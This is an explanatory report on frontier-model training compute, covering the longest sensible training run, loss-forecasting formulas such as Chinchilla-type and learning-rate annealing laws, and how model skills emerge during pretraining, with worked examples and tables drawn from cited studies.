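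**Limits of data.** Even the dense model's 48 trillion tokens are three times what Meta used for Llama 3.1 405B. Hoffmann and colleagues expected more text to help only if its quality was high. Their models never saw the same text twice, so their results don't cover a developer that has to repeat text. Better text can also reduce the amount needed. A developer short of good text can build a larger model than the rule suggests, generate text with another model, or move compute to RL.

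### Why GPT-5 probably used less compute than GPT-4.5

Each earlier GPT generation used roughly 100 times as much training compute as the one before. According to Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?*, GPT-5 would have needed 10²⁷ FLOP of pretraining to continue the pattern. Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025) concludes that GPT-5 very likely used less training compute than GPT-4.5, which OpenAI released earlier the same year.

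Epoch AI's explanation is that the stages after pretraining had become a much better use of compute. Until recently, most developers had spent about 100 times as much compute on pretraining as on everything after it. Around September 2024, new methods for training reasoning models made tripling the compute for the later stages at least as useful as tripling it for pretraining, even though it added only about 2% to the total. Epoch AI estimates that developers could now match an older model with about a tenth of its pretraining compute. In its example, a model with $20 million of pretraining and $2 million of later training matches an older one with $200 million and $2 million. The tenfold saving is a rough estimate from limited data and depends on the test used.

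OpenAI could in principle have used the new methods on a model as large as GPT-4.5, but Epoch AI thinks the company lacked the time, the compute for experiments and enough good training tasks. A larger model takes longer to generate attempts, which makes every RL experiment slower and more expensive. OpenAI was also under pressure from competitors. Josh You of Epoch AI told the publication Transformer he believed OpenAI had found GPT-4.5 worse at coding than Anthropic's smaller Claude 3.6 Sonnet. Epoch AI is less sure how much the cost of serving GPT-5 mattered, since OpenAI could have trained a large model and then used it to train a small one.

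This is an outsider's reconstruction, but it fits the very small fall in loss between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2.

Epoch AI did not expect such small amounts of compute to keep producing gains. It cited an estimate that developers could increase compute for reasoning training tenfold every four months. At that pace, a stage that starts at 1% of pretraining compute matches pretraining in eight months, and tripling it then doubles the compute for the whole run. Epoch AI therefore predicted that GPT-6 would probably use more compute than GPT-4.5. The main estimate for Astra fits this prediction but can't confirm it, because the range for Astra starts at 3 × 10²⁶ FLOP, and Epoch AI put GPT-4.5's training compute only a little below that of Grok 4, which used about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP.

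### How much goes to experiments

Developers rarely publish how they divide a final run between pretraining and RL. The split also depends on whether it is measured in chip time or FLOP, because RL usually has lower utilization. If RL took half the chip time but ran at a quarter of pretraining's utilization, it would account for a fifth of the FLOP.

There is better evidence on how much goes to final runs as a whole. Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, compared three companies:

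| Company | Spending on R&D compute | Period | Share for final training runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | $5 billion | 2024 | 9.6% |
| MiniMax | $141 million | Late 2024 to late 2025 | 22.6% |
| Z.ai | $216 million | Mid-2024 to mid-2025 | 12.3% |

Most of the remaining spending went to experiments, generating training data, and models that the companies never released. The figures for the two Chinese companies, MiniMax and Z.ai, are based on spending they disclosed when they went public, but Denain and Wu had to estimate the cost of the final runs from assumed utilization and rental prices. Without its video models, MiniMax's share for final runs falls to about 12%. These are shares of spending, and final runs probably account for a larger share of the FLOP because experiments leave chips idle more often.

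Anthropic's stock-market filing gives newer figures but does not separate final training runs from experiments. The company spent $8.95 billion on compute in the first half of 2026. *Anthropic's IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* (Tom's Hardware, 2026) calculates that at most 27% of this went to serving customers and at least 66% to training, research and internal use.

A company can therefore greatly expand its computing without making the training run for its next model much larger. GPT-5 may be an example. Its final run was probably smaller than GPT-4.5's, but Epoch AI thinks its whole development used more compute, because OpenAI's yearly spending on R&D compute was due to grow from about $5 billion to $9 billion. According to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer*, OpenAI has since committed to spend about $50 billion on all its computing in 2026, roughly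 triple the 2025 amount. Even a small share of that could pay for a very large run.

### The longest sensible run

A developer must also decide when to start training. If it waits, it can use better chips and methods, but it has less time to train before the planned release. *The longest training run* (Sevilla, Besiroglu and colleagues, 2022) calculates when the gain from waiting equals the loss.

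Suppose a run starts at time S and must end at time T. Effective compute means compute adjusted for better methods, so a method that halves the compute needed for a result doubles it. If the effective compute available per month to a new run grows at a continuous rate g, and each run keeps the chips and methods it started with, the run's total is

F = K × e^(gS) × (T − S)

where K is a constant. A later start increases the exponential factor but shortens the time left. To find the best start, set the derivative with respect to S to zero:

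K × e^(gS) × [g(T − S) − 1] = 0, so T − S = 1/g

The growth rate g is the natural logarithm of the yearly growth factor, so growth of 1.4 times a year means g = 0.34, not 0.4. A training run longer than 1/g years would deliver less than one that started later and finished on the same day.

| What improves | Growth per year | g | Longest sensible run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hardware for the same money | 1.4 times | 0.34 | 3.0 years |
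| Hardware, and algorithms at 3 times a year | 4.2 times | 1.44 | 8.4 months |
| Hardware, algorithms and budgets | 10 times | 2.30 | 5.2 months |

The tenfold rate roughly matches recent history. Epoch AI estimates that the training compute of frontier models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020. Longer runs account for a factor of about 1.4, which leaves about 3.6 for better chips and larger budgets. Multiplying that 3.6 by 3 for better algorithms gives about 11.

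A training run half as long as the best length still reaches 82% of the maximum effective compute, so a modest commercial advantage from releasing early can justify a much shorter run.

### New chips during a run, and further training after it

The derivation assumes that a run keeps its original chips. In practice, a developer can stop at a checkpoint and resume on a different or larger system, which greatly weakens the case for waiting. Suppose a company has 100,000 chips, expects 100,000 more in 45 days and must finish training in 90 days. If it starts at once and never adds chips, it gets 9 million chip-days. If it waits 45 days and then trains on all 200,000, it also gets 9 million. If it starts at once and adds the new chips when they arrive, it gets 13.5 million.

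If developers can add chips during a run, growing budgets give them no reason to delay starting, because new money can buy chips for a run already in progress. Better algorithms are still a reason to delay, since Sevilla and colleagues assume that the training method stays fixed from the start. In a case they added in May 2026, being able to add chips raises the longest sensible run from 6.5 to 10.2 months at their original growth rates. At the faster rates in the table, the same equation gives about 7 months instead of 5.

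Chips also improve in jumps. If Rubin trains twice as fast as GB300 for the same money, waiting for it makes sense only if it arrives before half the time to the deadline has passed. A developer with six months left would need it in less than three months, and would still risk early hardware faults.

Past developers don't seem to have reasoned this way. *Empirical evidence against the longest training run* examines 95 runs and finds that their chips were on average 2.5 years old, so developers got about half the performance the same money could have bought. A company that already owns chips may sensibly use them instead of waiting, and it can use them again after the run. The longest run in the data lasted six months, which is consistent with most of the limits Sevilla and colleagues calculated but is weak support for their explanation. Researchers connected with EleutherAI, a group that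 develops open models, also made the second-hand claim that OpenAI had lengthened GPT-4's training by changing its hardware partway through.

A reader of *The longest training run* on the Alignment Forum objected that developers will have strong reasons to keep training their existing models. A developer can put a finished base model through more pretraining or a new round of RL and release several versions from it, so training no longer ends at the deadline. New data and RL methods can improve an old base model, but a change to its basic design usually requires a new one. The 1/g limit is therefore better understood as a limit on how long to keep one design before starting again.

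Epoch AI now estimates that the longest sensible training run is 8.6 months, with a 90% interval of 6.1 to 14.2 months. It assumes that hardware improves 1.35-fold a year and algorithms 3-fold, and it leaves out budgets because developers can add chips during a run. Training times of frontier models have grown about 1.4-fold a year since 2020, based on 38 models. On that trend, they would reach the limit around May 2027, with an interval of August 2025 to September 2029. After that, developers would need to add chips faster to keep training compute growing at the same rate.

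Actual runs are often much shorter. In an undated comment on *Empirical evidence against the longest training run*, someone at Epoch AI wrote that recent large runs often took up to 90 days, citing Llama 3. As the commenter understood it, developers mostly weigh the improvement they see during training against the attention and market share they would lose by releasing later. If a company says that a model has been training for more than about nine months, it is probably counting several stages or runs, so multiplying the whole period by the speed of the newest chips would not give outsiders a reliable estimate of the compute used.

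## Predicting how far the loss will fall in a pretraining run

During pretraining, the loss falls quickly at first and then more and more slowly, but it rarely stops falling. Researchers have found formulas that describe this slowdown well enough for a developer to forecast the final loss before starting a run. Outsiders can use the same formulas to judge roughly how much more pretraining could add, provided they know whether a given loss comes from a finished run.

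### Why the loss keeps falling

Every batch of text contains common words and basic grammar, so a model learns these early. It may see a particular historical fact or programming library only once in billions of tokens, so it learns such things late, and each improves only a few predictions. *A Multi-Power Law for Loss Curve Prediction Across Learning Rate Schedules* (Luo, Wen and colleagues, 2025) mentions a simple theory of this kind, in which the loss can follow a power law if the frequencies of separate pieces of knowledge do. In a power law, every doubling of one quantity multiplies another by the same factor.

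The theory assumes that the model never runs out of patterns to learn. *From Spectra to Joint Schedules in LLM Pre-training* (2026) warns that an apparent power law may end once the model has exhausted a limited range of slow-to-learn patterns.

An early and influential study, *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (2020), related the loss directly to compute:

L = (k/C)^0.054

Here k is a constant. With this exponent, ten times the compute lowers the loss by about 12%. *Logarithmic-time Schedules for Scaling Language Models with Momentum* (2026) surveys later work and finds an exponent of about 0.05 in nearly every study that used this kind of formula. Such a formula can't hold forever, because the loss would eventually approach zero. The 2020 study found that its formulas for compute and data would contradict each other at some scale, and predicted that they would fail before that point.

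### The formula for a finished run

The formula of Hoffmann and colleagues, L(N,D) = E + A/N^α + B/D^β, avoids this problem because the loss can never fall below E. Besiroglu and colleagues estimated its five constants again from 240 of the original runs:

L(N,D) = 1.8172 + 482.01/N^0.3478 + 2085.43/D^0.3658

For a model with 70 billion parameters, the size of Chinchilla, it gives these losses:

| Training tokens | Floor | Model-size term | Data term | Final loss |
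|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.35 trillion | 1.817 | 0.081 | 0.125 | 2.02 |
| 0.7 trillion | 1.817 | 0.081 | 0.097 | 2.00 |
| 1.4 trillion | 1.817 | 0.081 | 0.075 | 1.97 |

Each doubling of the text multiplies the data term by 2^−0.3658, or 0.78. The first doubling lowers the loss by 0.028, the second lowers it by 0.022, and a third, to 2.8 trillion tokens, would lower it by 0.017. Even unlimited text would lower the loss only to about 1.90, because more text does not reduce the model-size term.

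The total loss falls by only 2.5% from the first row to the last, but the part above the floor shrinks by about a quarter. Under this formula, the loss never levels off completely, however long the run. Meta wrote that the training curves of its Llama 2 models "did not show any sign of saturation", which *Scaling with Collapse* (Bergsma, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) quotes as an example of how vague such judgments are. A loss that is still falling is therefore weak evidence that much more training would be worthwhile.

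The constants are less certain than their four decimal places suggest. Besiroglu and colleagues had to reconstruct the data from the colours of points in a published chart, which limited the precision of each loss to about 0.01. They give a standard error of 0.03 for the floor, which is larger than the gain from either doubling in the table. Hoffmann and colleagues rounded their published data exponent from 0.2849 to 0.28, which alone inflated the data term by about 13% for a typical run.

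Different combinations of constants can also fit the same runs almost equally well, since a higher floor can offset a steeper exponent. Researchers therefore run the fitting program from many starting points and keep the best result. The usual grid has 4,500 of them, according to *Ambiguous Fits* (2026). *Problems with Chinchilla Approach 2* (2026) fitted the formula to 217 of the smaller runs, all below 10²¹ FLOP, and obtained a floor of 1.89 to 1.91 and a data exponent of 0.44 to 0.46. For 70 billion parameters and 1.4 trillion tokens, those constants give a loss of 2.01 to 2.02. The difference from 1.97 is nearly as large as the gain from quadrupling the text.

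Predictions become less certain the further they extend beyond the data. For a dense model with an Astra-sized budget, with 2.4 trillion parameters and 48 trillion tokens, the corrected formula gives a loss of 1.86, which is 0.044 above the floor. A law with no floor and an exponent of 0.05, starting from Chinchilla's 1.97, would give 1.39. Almost all of the difference between the two predictions comes from the assumption about the floor. Neither number is a forecast for GPT-6 Astra, because the constants apply only to the text, tokens and model design that Hoffmann and colleagues used.

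The formula also assumes that the developer has chosen good training settings. *ArchSpace* (2026) adds two terms that raise the predicted loss when the update size or batch size differs from the best value. Predictions can also be too high. *Configuration-to-Performance Scaling Law with Neural Ansatz* (2026) trained a language model to predict final losses from a run's settings. At the largest size tested, about a billion parameters, it tended to overestimate the loss, partly because the underlying Chinchilla-type formula already did.

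### OpenAI's forecast for GPT-4

The best-known forecast for a frontier model dates from 2023. OpenAI trained a series of much smaller models, the largest with at most a ten-thousandth of GPT-4's compute, and fitted the curve

L(C) = aC^−b + c

to their final losses. Here c is the floor, and compute alone is enough to describe a run if the developer scales up parameters and text together in a consistent way. OpenAI then extended the curve to GPT-4's compute. According to *Logarithmic-time Schedules for Scaling Language Models with Momentum*, the result accurately predicted GPT-4's final loss on the company's internal program code. If GPT-4 took about 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP, as Epoch AI estimates, the largest of the small models used no more than about 2 × 10²¹, roughly the pretraining compute of the 1-billion-parameter model in *EvoLM*.

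This result is strong evidence that a developer can predict loss over a very large increase in compute, but it is a single case, and a company is more likely to publish a forecast that succeeded. The method works only while the small models and the large one share a recipe, so a developer who changes the data or the design has to train a new series of small models. Outsiders don't have the losses of those small models, so they can't make this kind of forecast for a new frontier model.

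### Why an unfinished run has a higher loss

Hoffmann and colleagues fitted their formula to the final losses of completed runs, so it can predict too low a loss for a run still in progress. For example, a 70-billion-parameter model that has trained on 0.7 trillion of a planned 1.4 trillion tokens will have a higher loss than the 2.00 in the table. Its learning rate has not finished decaying, as it would have in a run planned for 0.7 trillion tokens.

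The learning rate controls the size of each parameter update. Developers usually raise it from zero to its peak over the first few thousand steps, because large updates can do damage while the parameters are still mostly random. Many then lower it gradually along a cosine curve, often to a tenth of the peak. Others hold it constant for most of the run and lower it only in the last 10% to 20% of steps.

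Shrinking the updates lowers the loss because each update is partly random. Part of an update would help with almost any text, and part reflects the quirks of a single batch. *Scaling Law with Learning Rate Annealing* (Tissue, Wang and Wang, 2024) compares training to going down a slide with curved sides. Large updates move the model down the slide quickly, but they also throw it from side to side, so it spends much of its time partway up the sides. When the updates shrink, the model settles towards the middle and its loss drops sharply. Smaller updates also slow its progress down the slide, so developers don't start the decay right away.

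Tissue and colleagues express this in a formula for the loss at any step s:

L(s) = L₀ + A × S₁^−α − C × S₂

S₁ is the sum of all learning rates up to that step and represents how far training has progressed. S₂ measures the effect of the decay so far. It builds up with a delay, because the loss keeps falling for a while after each cut in the learning rate. In this formula, C is a constant, not compute.

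For a model with 594 million parameters and a peak learning rate of 0.0002, they found L₀ = 2.628, A = 0.429, α = 0.550 and C = 0.411. With these constants one can work out a run of 20,000 steps that holds the rate constant for 16,000 steps and then lowers it evenly to zero:

| Point in the run | Loss |
|---|---|
| Step 16,000, just before decay | 2.854 |
| Step 20,000, if the rate had stayed constant | 2.828 |
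| Step 20,000, after decay | 2.778 |

The last fifth of the run lowers the loss by 0.076 if the learning rate decays and by 0.026 if it stays constant. At a constant rate, the model would need almost 34,000 steps to reach a loss of 2.778. Extending the curve from step 16,000 would therefore miss about two-thirds of the remaining improvement. Extending the steep part of the curve would overestimate the improvement, because the drop ends soon after the learning rate reaches zero. If the developer later raises the rate to continue pretraining, the loss rises at first.

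A cosine schedule spreads the learning-rate decay over most of the run, so the loss does not drop suddenly, but a checkpoint from the middle still lacks part of the gain from the decay. Increasing the batch size during a run can also bend the loss curve, even if the learning rate stays the same, because larger batches average out more of the randomness in the gradient.

Averaging checkpoints also removes some of the random movement. In *Trajectory Soup*, Huang, Tian and colleagues (2026) averaged the parameters of several checkpoints from the mid-training stage of the same run, and the combined model had a lower loss than the separate checkpoints. A developer can average checkpoints to estimate roughly what the model would be like after learning-rate decay, without training it further.

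### Forecasting the rest of a run

A developer that holds the learning rate constant can measure directly how good its model would be if training ended now. It copies the latest checkpoint, runs a short learning-rate decay on the copy and measures the loss, while the main run continues at the full rate. Luo and colleagues name Hägele and colleagues (2024) among those who have trained with a constant rate and a late decay. If the decay makes up 10% to 20% of the finished run, each test adds between a ninth and a quarter as many steps as the main run has already taken.

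The developer measures the loss at that one point instead of forecasting it, so most of the error should come from chance. When Luo and colleagues trained a small model three times with different random starting values, the standard deviation of the losses was only about 0.001. To predict the loss at a later date, the developer still has to run several such tests and extend the trend.

Scaling laws that include the learning rate can predict the whole loss curve. Tissue and colleagues fitted their formula to two runs of 20,000 steps, one with a constant learning rate and one with a cosine schedule. They then used it to predict the loss in runs of 60,000 steps with schedules not used in the fitting. The average error was about 0.2%, or about 0.006 for a loss of 2.8, which is far smaller than the effect of learning rate decay.

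Luo and colleagues replaced the last term of the formula. They had trained models with a sudden cut in the learning rate and found that the extra drop in loss grew to about 0.09 before levelling off. It grew more slowly than the formula of Tissue and colleagues allows. Their own version adds up the effect of every cut:

extra drop = B × Σ (η_(k−1) − η_k) × [1 − (C × η_k^−γ × S_k + 1)^−β]

η_k is the learning rate at step k, and S_k is the sum of the learning rates from step k onwards. B, C, γ and β are constants that the researchers fit to a few runs. The first bracket is the size of the cut. The second rises from near 0 towards 1 as training continues, so a recent cut has had little effect yet and an old one has had nearly all of it.

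Luo and colleagues' method predicted the loss of models with 25 to 400 million parameters with an average error of about 0.004 to 0.005, compared with 0.005 to 0.007 for the formula of Tissue and colleagues. It also worked for a model with a billion parameters, where Luo and colleagues used runs of 24,000 steps to predict the loss in runs of 72,000. The method became less accurate at higher peak learning rates and in long runs.

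Such precision is useful mainly to the developer, which knows the planned schedule and has the losses from earlier runs. Newer work makes the laws easier to transfer between training methods. *Effective Learning Rate Governs Loss Dynamics in Language Model Pretraining* (2026) replaces the ordinary learning rate with an effective one, roughly the size of the updates relative to the size of the parameters. A law fitted to runs that used some methods of controlling parameter size then also worked for a method not used in those runs.

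Predictions for a much longer run depend heavily on the exponent. *Convex Dominance in Deep Learning I* (2026) proposes that the gap between the loss and its lowest reachable value is inversely proportional to the square root of the number of steps, if the developer adjusts the peak learning rate to the length of the run. Four times as many steps would halve the gap. With the exponent that Besiroglu and colleagues found, four times as much text would shrink the data term by only 40%.

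A third method compares the shape of the whole loss curve with a smaller model's. In *Scaling Collapse Reveals Universal Dynamics in Compute-Optimally Trained Neural Networks* (2025), Qiu, Xiao and colleagues plotted the loss above the floor, as a multiple of its final value, against the share of training completed. The curves of models of different sizes overlapped almost exactly, which the researchers call collapse.

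The loss formula helps to explain this. With the compute-optimal split, the data term at the end of a run is always α/β times the model-size term, whatever the size of the model. In the last row of the table for 70 billion parameters, for example, the two terms are nearly equal. After a share x of the run, the data term is larger than at the end by a factor of x^−β. Dividing the loss above the floor by its final value gives

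ℓ(x) = (r × x^−β + 1)/(r + 1), with r = α/β

The number of parameters has dropped out, so every model follows the same curve. With the exponents of Besiroglu and colleagues, the loss above the floor would be about 14% higher halfway through training than at the end. This derivation applies to a constant learning rate. When the learning rate decays, the shared curve has a different shape, but the models match each other even more closely. In Qiu and colleagues' experiments, models of different sizes differed less from one another late in training than repeated runs of the same model did. Those models had 10 to 80 million parameters and predicted images and chess moves, so the result alone is weak evidence about large language models.

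Bergsma and colleagues at the chip maker Cerebras found the same pattern in language models with up to 3.9 billion parameters. The curves match only if models of all sizes have the same number of tokens per parameter, the same learning-rate schedule, and the same share of the run over which the model in effect averages its updates. Meta's Llama 2 models did not share these settings, and their curves don't match.

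To forecast a large run, the developer first trains a small model to the end, then rescales the large model's unfinished loss curve until it lines up with the same part of the small model's curve. The scale factor is the predicted final loss. Bergsma and colleagues used this method to choose the best value of one training setting. They could stop the trial runs after 30% of training for a model with 1.7 billion parameters, and after 10% for one with 3.3 billion. In both cases, the chosen value led to almost the same final loss as the best value. Choosing the run with the lowest loss at that point worked for the larger model but not for the smaller one.

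These trials show that the method can rank settings, which is easier than predicting a loss exactly because an error shared by all the runs doesn't change their order. Frontier models are also hundreds of times larger than any model in these trials.

### How a run departs from its forecast

Engineers can also compare a run with its forecast to spot problems. The most visible problem is a loss spike, a sudden jump in the curve, after which the loss may return to its earlier path or settle on a higher one. As Bergsma and colleagues note, engineers still have to judge whether a run has recovered or should go back to an earlier checkpoint. If the loss returns to the forecast curve, the spike has probably done no lasting harm. In some runs the loss drifts slowly upwards instead, which is harder to notice.

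Bad data can be hard to recognise from the training loss, which depends on how difficult the text is as well as how good the model is. A batch of corrupted documents would make the loss jump, and a batch of nearly identical web pages would make it fall. So developers also measure the loss on a fixed set of text that the model doesn't train on. If only the training loss departs from the forecast, the training text has changed. If both losses do, the new text has probably affected the model.

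Repeated data tends to open a gap between the training loss and the loss on other text, because the model starts to memorise what it has already seen. Bergsma and colleagues found a similar gap late in the training of their larger models trained on 234 tokens per parameter. The training loss fell further than forecast while the loss on other text matched the forecast, so anyone who saw only the training loss would have overestimated the models.

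Repetition can also waste a long mid-training stage. When Huang and colleagues extended this stage in a single run, test scores rose, levelled off and then declined. They suggest that repeated exposure to a limited collection of text and random movement of the parameters are likely causes. Averaging the models from several shorter runs, all started from the same checkpoint, gave better results with the same total number of tokens. A curve that has levelled off may therefore reflect the limits of one run, and the developer may still be able to improve the model.

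Faults in numerical precision can stay hidden for much longer. In one of Bergsma and colleagues' runs, with 1.8 billion parameters, the training loss visibly rose only after 90% of training, and only in the smoothed curve. A comparison with a smaller model's curve showed that the run had begun to go wrong at about 60%, when the engineers restarted it on a different allocation of computing hardware. The cause was a numerical error in the code that calculated the loss, which occurred only when the hardware processed the text in pieces of certain sizes. Bergsma and colleagues corrected the error and restarted from a checkpoint saved before the curves had separated, and the loss then followed the smaller model's curve closely. A developer that moves a run to new chips partway through risks exposing the same kind of error.

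## Judging which skills improve as pretraining goes on

A loss forecast estimates how well a model will predict text on average, but not whether it will get better at writing programs or recalling facts. Most tokens in a test text can be predicted mainly from grammar, common phrases and the last few words. Suppose one token in a thousand requires long multiplication. If a model's loss on those tokens falls from 3 to 1, the probability it gives to the right token rises from 5% to 37%, but its average loss over the whole text falls by only 0.002. That is barely more than the random variation between repeated runs of the same small model.

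Real models can differ in this way too. Cheng, Aletras and Valentino (2026), in *Logic Before Language*, trained four models with 254 million parameters on the same web text, about 100 billion tokens of it. Three of the models had first trained on 2.5 billion tokens of artificial symbols, which followed the rules of sorting, of matching brackets or of formal logic. The researchers then tested all four on 17 simple tasks, such as changing the form of a word or answering a question about a short passage:

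| Preliminary training | Final loss | Average score |
|---|---|---|
| None | 2.414 | 77.3% |
| Sorting and similar procedures | 2.406 | 76.8% |
| Matching brackets | 2.405 | 80.3% |
| Formal logic | 2.405 | 87.4% |

The last two models have the same loss, but their scores are seven points apart. The model first trained on sorting has a lower loss than the model with no preliminary training, but it scores slightly lower. The researchers kept only tasks on which at least one of the three models with preliminary training reached 80%, which somewhat favours those models. That selection can't explain the seven-point gap between two models with equal loss.

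### The order in which skills appear

Models learn grammar early in pretraining. On a standard grammar test, all four of Cheng and colleagues' models reached about 80% within 10 to 25 billion tokens and hardly improved after that, while their average on the 17 tasks kept rising until the end of training.

Several developers of open models publish checkpoints from throughout pretraining, which lets researchers follow other skills. The best-known families are Pythia and OLMo. In *What Do Language Models Learn and When?*, Liu, Sun and colleagues (2026) tested nine models on 91 small tasks. The models had 410 million to 13 billion parameters and included Pythia, OLMo 2 and OLMo 3. They used about 20 checkpoints per model, all from the first trillion tokens, and counted a task as learned once accuracy passed a fixed level, such as 80%.

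Models learned to copy text first. They then learned to do simple operations on words and find facts in a passage, followed by logic and simple general knowledge, and finally arithmetic with several steps and more complex reasoning. They usually learned tasks that combined two skills after learning each skill separately. For example, turning "run" into "RUNNING" requires a model to form the new word and capitalise it.

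Models reached fixed accuracy levels on the tasks in a similar order. The rank correlation, which is 1 for identical orders and 0 for unrelated ones, averaged 0.81 and ranged from 0.64 to 0.93. The order was no longer consistent when Liu and colleagues measured when each model reached a given share of its own best score, so the shared order may partly reflect how hard the tasks are. The number of tokens needed also varied between models, so an observer can use the order to guess what a model will learn next, but not when.

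More demanding tests take much longer to level off. *ZGCM-1* (2026) describes an open model with 7 billion parameters from the Zhongguancun Academy in China. Its developers tested 54 checkpoints without any fine-tuning. The scores below are averages over five neighbouring checkpoints:

| Test | Skill | 0.04–0.07 trillion tokens | About 1.0 trillion | About 2.5 trillion | 3.7–4.2 trillion |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
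| MMLU | Exam knowledge | 26.4% | 48.3% | 56.9% | 59.5% |
| WinoGrande | Resolving ambiguous references | 50.7% | 66.0% | 66.1% | 69.0% |
| GSM8K | School mathematics | 11.5% | 38.6% | 57.1% | 59.1% |
| GSM-Symbolic | Variants of those problems | 1.2% | 25.6% | 49.2% | 64.0% |
| HumanEval | Short programs | 13.7% | 28.3% | 36.5% | 43.5% |

At the first point, the model scored close to chance on MMLU, which has four options per question, and on WinoGrande, which has two. By 2.5 trillion tokens, it had made 92% of its total gain on MMLU but only 76% of its gain on HumanEval. The last 1.7 trillion tokens added 2.6 points on MMLU and 7.1 on HumanEval. The WinoGrande score stayed flat between 1.0 and 2.5 trillion tokens and then rose again, so a flat stretch doesn't prove that a skill has reached its limit.

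The smaller changes in score may be due to chance. The developers used only 50 questions from GSM-Symbolic, so one answer changes the score by two points. They also added more code and mathematics to the training text after the first trillion tokens, so some of the late gain in programming probably comes from that change rather than from longer training.

Factual recall can also come late. In *Tracing the Representation Geometry of Language Models from Pretraining to Post-training*, Li, Agrawal and colleagues (2025) followed Pythia models with 1 to 12 billion parameters. Accuracy on multiple-choice science questions rose through most of pretraining, while accuracy on trivia questions without answer options rose mainly in the last phase.

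Li and colleagues identified the phases from the models' internal activity, the numbers a model computes while it processes text. After a short warm-up, this activity spread over more and more independent directions, and the models' predictions increasingly matched how often short phrases occurred in the training text. Later, the activity concentrated in fewer directions and the match stopped improving, while accuracy on the trivia questions rose. The change was not visible in the loss, which fell steadily throughout.

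Character traits also develop at different times. In *Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining*, Moskvoretskii, Glandorf and colleagues (2026) had checkpoints of OLMo 3 7B continue stories about a character with a given trait, such as malice, and about one with the opposite trait. They took the average difference in internal activity between the two and added this difference back while the model wrote, to see whether the trait became stronger.

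The method worked after 0.22% of pretraining. The effect for malice reached full strength by about 12 billion tokens, while the effect for humour had barely appeared by the end. Apertus 8B, an open multilingual model, gave broadly similar results. The effects may begin even earlier, because the method needs a model that can already write coherent text. Applying differences measured in early checkpoints to the finished OLMo 3 model also changed its behaviour, so developers can study some undesirable traits long before a run ends.

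### Whether abilities appear suddenly

In 2022, Wei and colleagues reported that on some tasks small models scored no better than chance, while models above a certain size did far better. They called such abilities emergent. If abilities really appear this way, a developer that tests a checkpoint just before the jump will get no warning of it.

Schaeffer and colleagues replied in 2023 that many of the jumps came from all-or-nothing scoring. Suppose a task takes n steps, the model gets each one right with probability p, and a single mistake spoils the result. If mistakes are independent, the model completes the task with probability pⁿ:

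| Success at each step | 5 steps | 20 steps | 100 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 59% | 12% | 0.003% |
| 95% | 77% | 36% | 0.6% |
| 99% | 95% | 82% | 37% |

As a model's accuracy on each step rises gradually from 90% to 99%, its success rate on 20-step tasks rises from 12% to 82%. On 100-step tasks, it goes from almost never succeeding to succeeding more than a third of the time. The loss on each step falls only from 0.105 to 0.010. A test that gives credit for each correct step would show the improvement much earlier.

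Multiple-choice tests can hide progress in a similar way. If a model raises the probability it assigns to the right answer from 10% to 30% but still assigns 35% to a wrong one, its score on that question remains zero.

The table is only a rough model. Mistakes often cluster in the hardest problems, so more of the other problems have none, which raises the overall success rate. A model that checks its work can also recover from a wrong step. Both effects matter in tests of agent skills, where a model uses tools over many steps.

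Changing the scoring doesn't remove every jump. Du and colleagues argued in 2024 that some abilities stay near chance until the loss falls below a threshold, even with smoother scoring. Lourie, Hu and Cho (2025), in *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks*, point to other work on tasks that remain "stubbornly emergent". One possible reason is that a task needs several skills at once, so progress on one doesn't raise the score until the model has learned the others.

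Schaeffer and colleagues' explanation probably accounts for many of the reported jumps, but the jumps still matter. Someone who needs a working program gains little from one that is 90% correct, and some dangerous tasks also succeed only if completed in full. Developers therefore need step-by-step scores to anticipate new abilities and whole-task scores to judge what the model can do now.

Loss thresholds would be useful to a developer that can forecast its own loss, but someone has to find each threshold first. One company's threshold usually won't apply to another's models, because the companies measure loss differently.

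### How well loss predicts test scores

When loss does predict a score, a simple curve often describes the relation:

y = a × e^(cL) + b

Here y is the score, L is the loss on a fixed set of text, and a, b and c are constants fitted to smaller or earlier models. Lourie and colleagues re-examined 46 tasks from an earlier study and found a close fit of this kind for only 18 of them, or 39%. On the other 28, scores fell as the loss improved, rose and then fell, jumped, varied too much to show a clear curve, or had no trend.

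The text used to measure loss also mattered. Lourie and colleagues compared models trained on two collections of web text, C4 and RedPajama, using a test of choosing sensible endings for short descriptions. When they measured loss on C4, both groups followed the same curve. When they measured it on program code, the models trained on C4 seemed to do better at the same loss. On a test of answering questions in conversation, switching from C4 to code reversed which group looked better. Loss on code is a poor measure of how well a model handles everyday language, so a single published loss figure can be misleading.

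Small changes to a test can matter as much. One study found that scores on a common-sense test rose and fell irregularly as the loss improved, while another, which used a different number of answer options, found a clean curve. A test of yes-or-no questions showed no trend in one study because the models' losses were too close together. The 39% therefore describes one set of models and tests, and is a poor estimate of the share of a frontier model's abilities that a developer could predict.

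Later work is more optimistic, at least for controlled experiments. *Revisiting the Scaling Properties of Downstream Metrics in Large Language Model Training* (2025) concludes that a simple law can predict benchmark accuracy from training compute, without predicting the loss first. In *Bridging Compute- and Data-Optimal Pretraining* (2026), models with 14 to 600 million parameters trained on repeated or paraphrased text. On each task, all runs fell on a single curve that rose steadily as the loss improved.

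Poor tuning may explain some of the earlier failures. Lourie, Cho and colleagues (2026), in *Small-Scale Experiments*, tried up to 256 combinations of training settings for models with as few as 4 million parameters. They could not find a reliable scaling law for the loss with 4 or 16 combinations, but the law was visible with 64 and accurate with 256. Small models are much more sensitive to their settings than larger ones, and a badly tuned series of models can look irregular even if the underlying relation is smooth. The researchers suggest that this problem carries over to predictions of task scores and gets worse there.

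They also rely on a 2025 finding by Mayilvahanan and colleagues that models with the same loss have the same abilities if they learned from the same data, regardless of their size, design or training settings. Cheng and colleagues' result is consistent with this, because their models had different preliminary training and so had not learned from exactly the same data. That training used only 2.5 billion tokens, about 2% of the total, so even a small difference in data can give models with the same loss different abilities. *Forecasting Downstream Performance of LLMs With Proxy Metrics* (2026) also cites experiments in which models with identical loss performed substantially differently on tasks.

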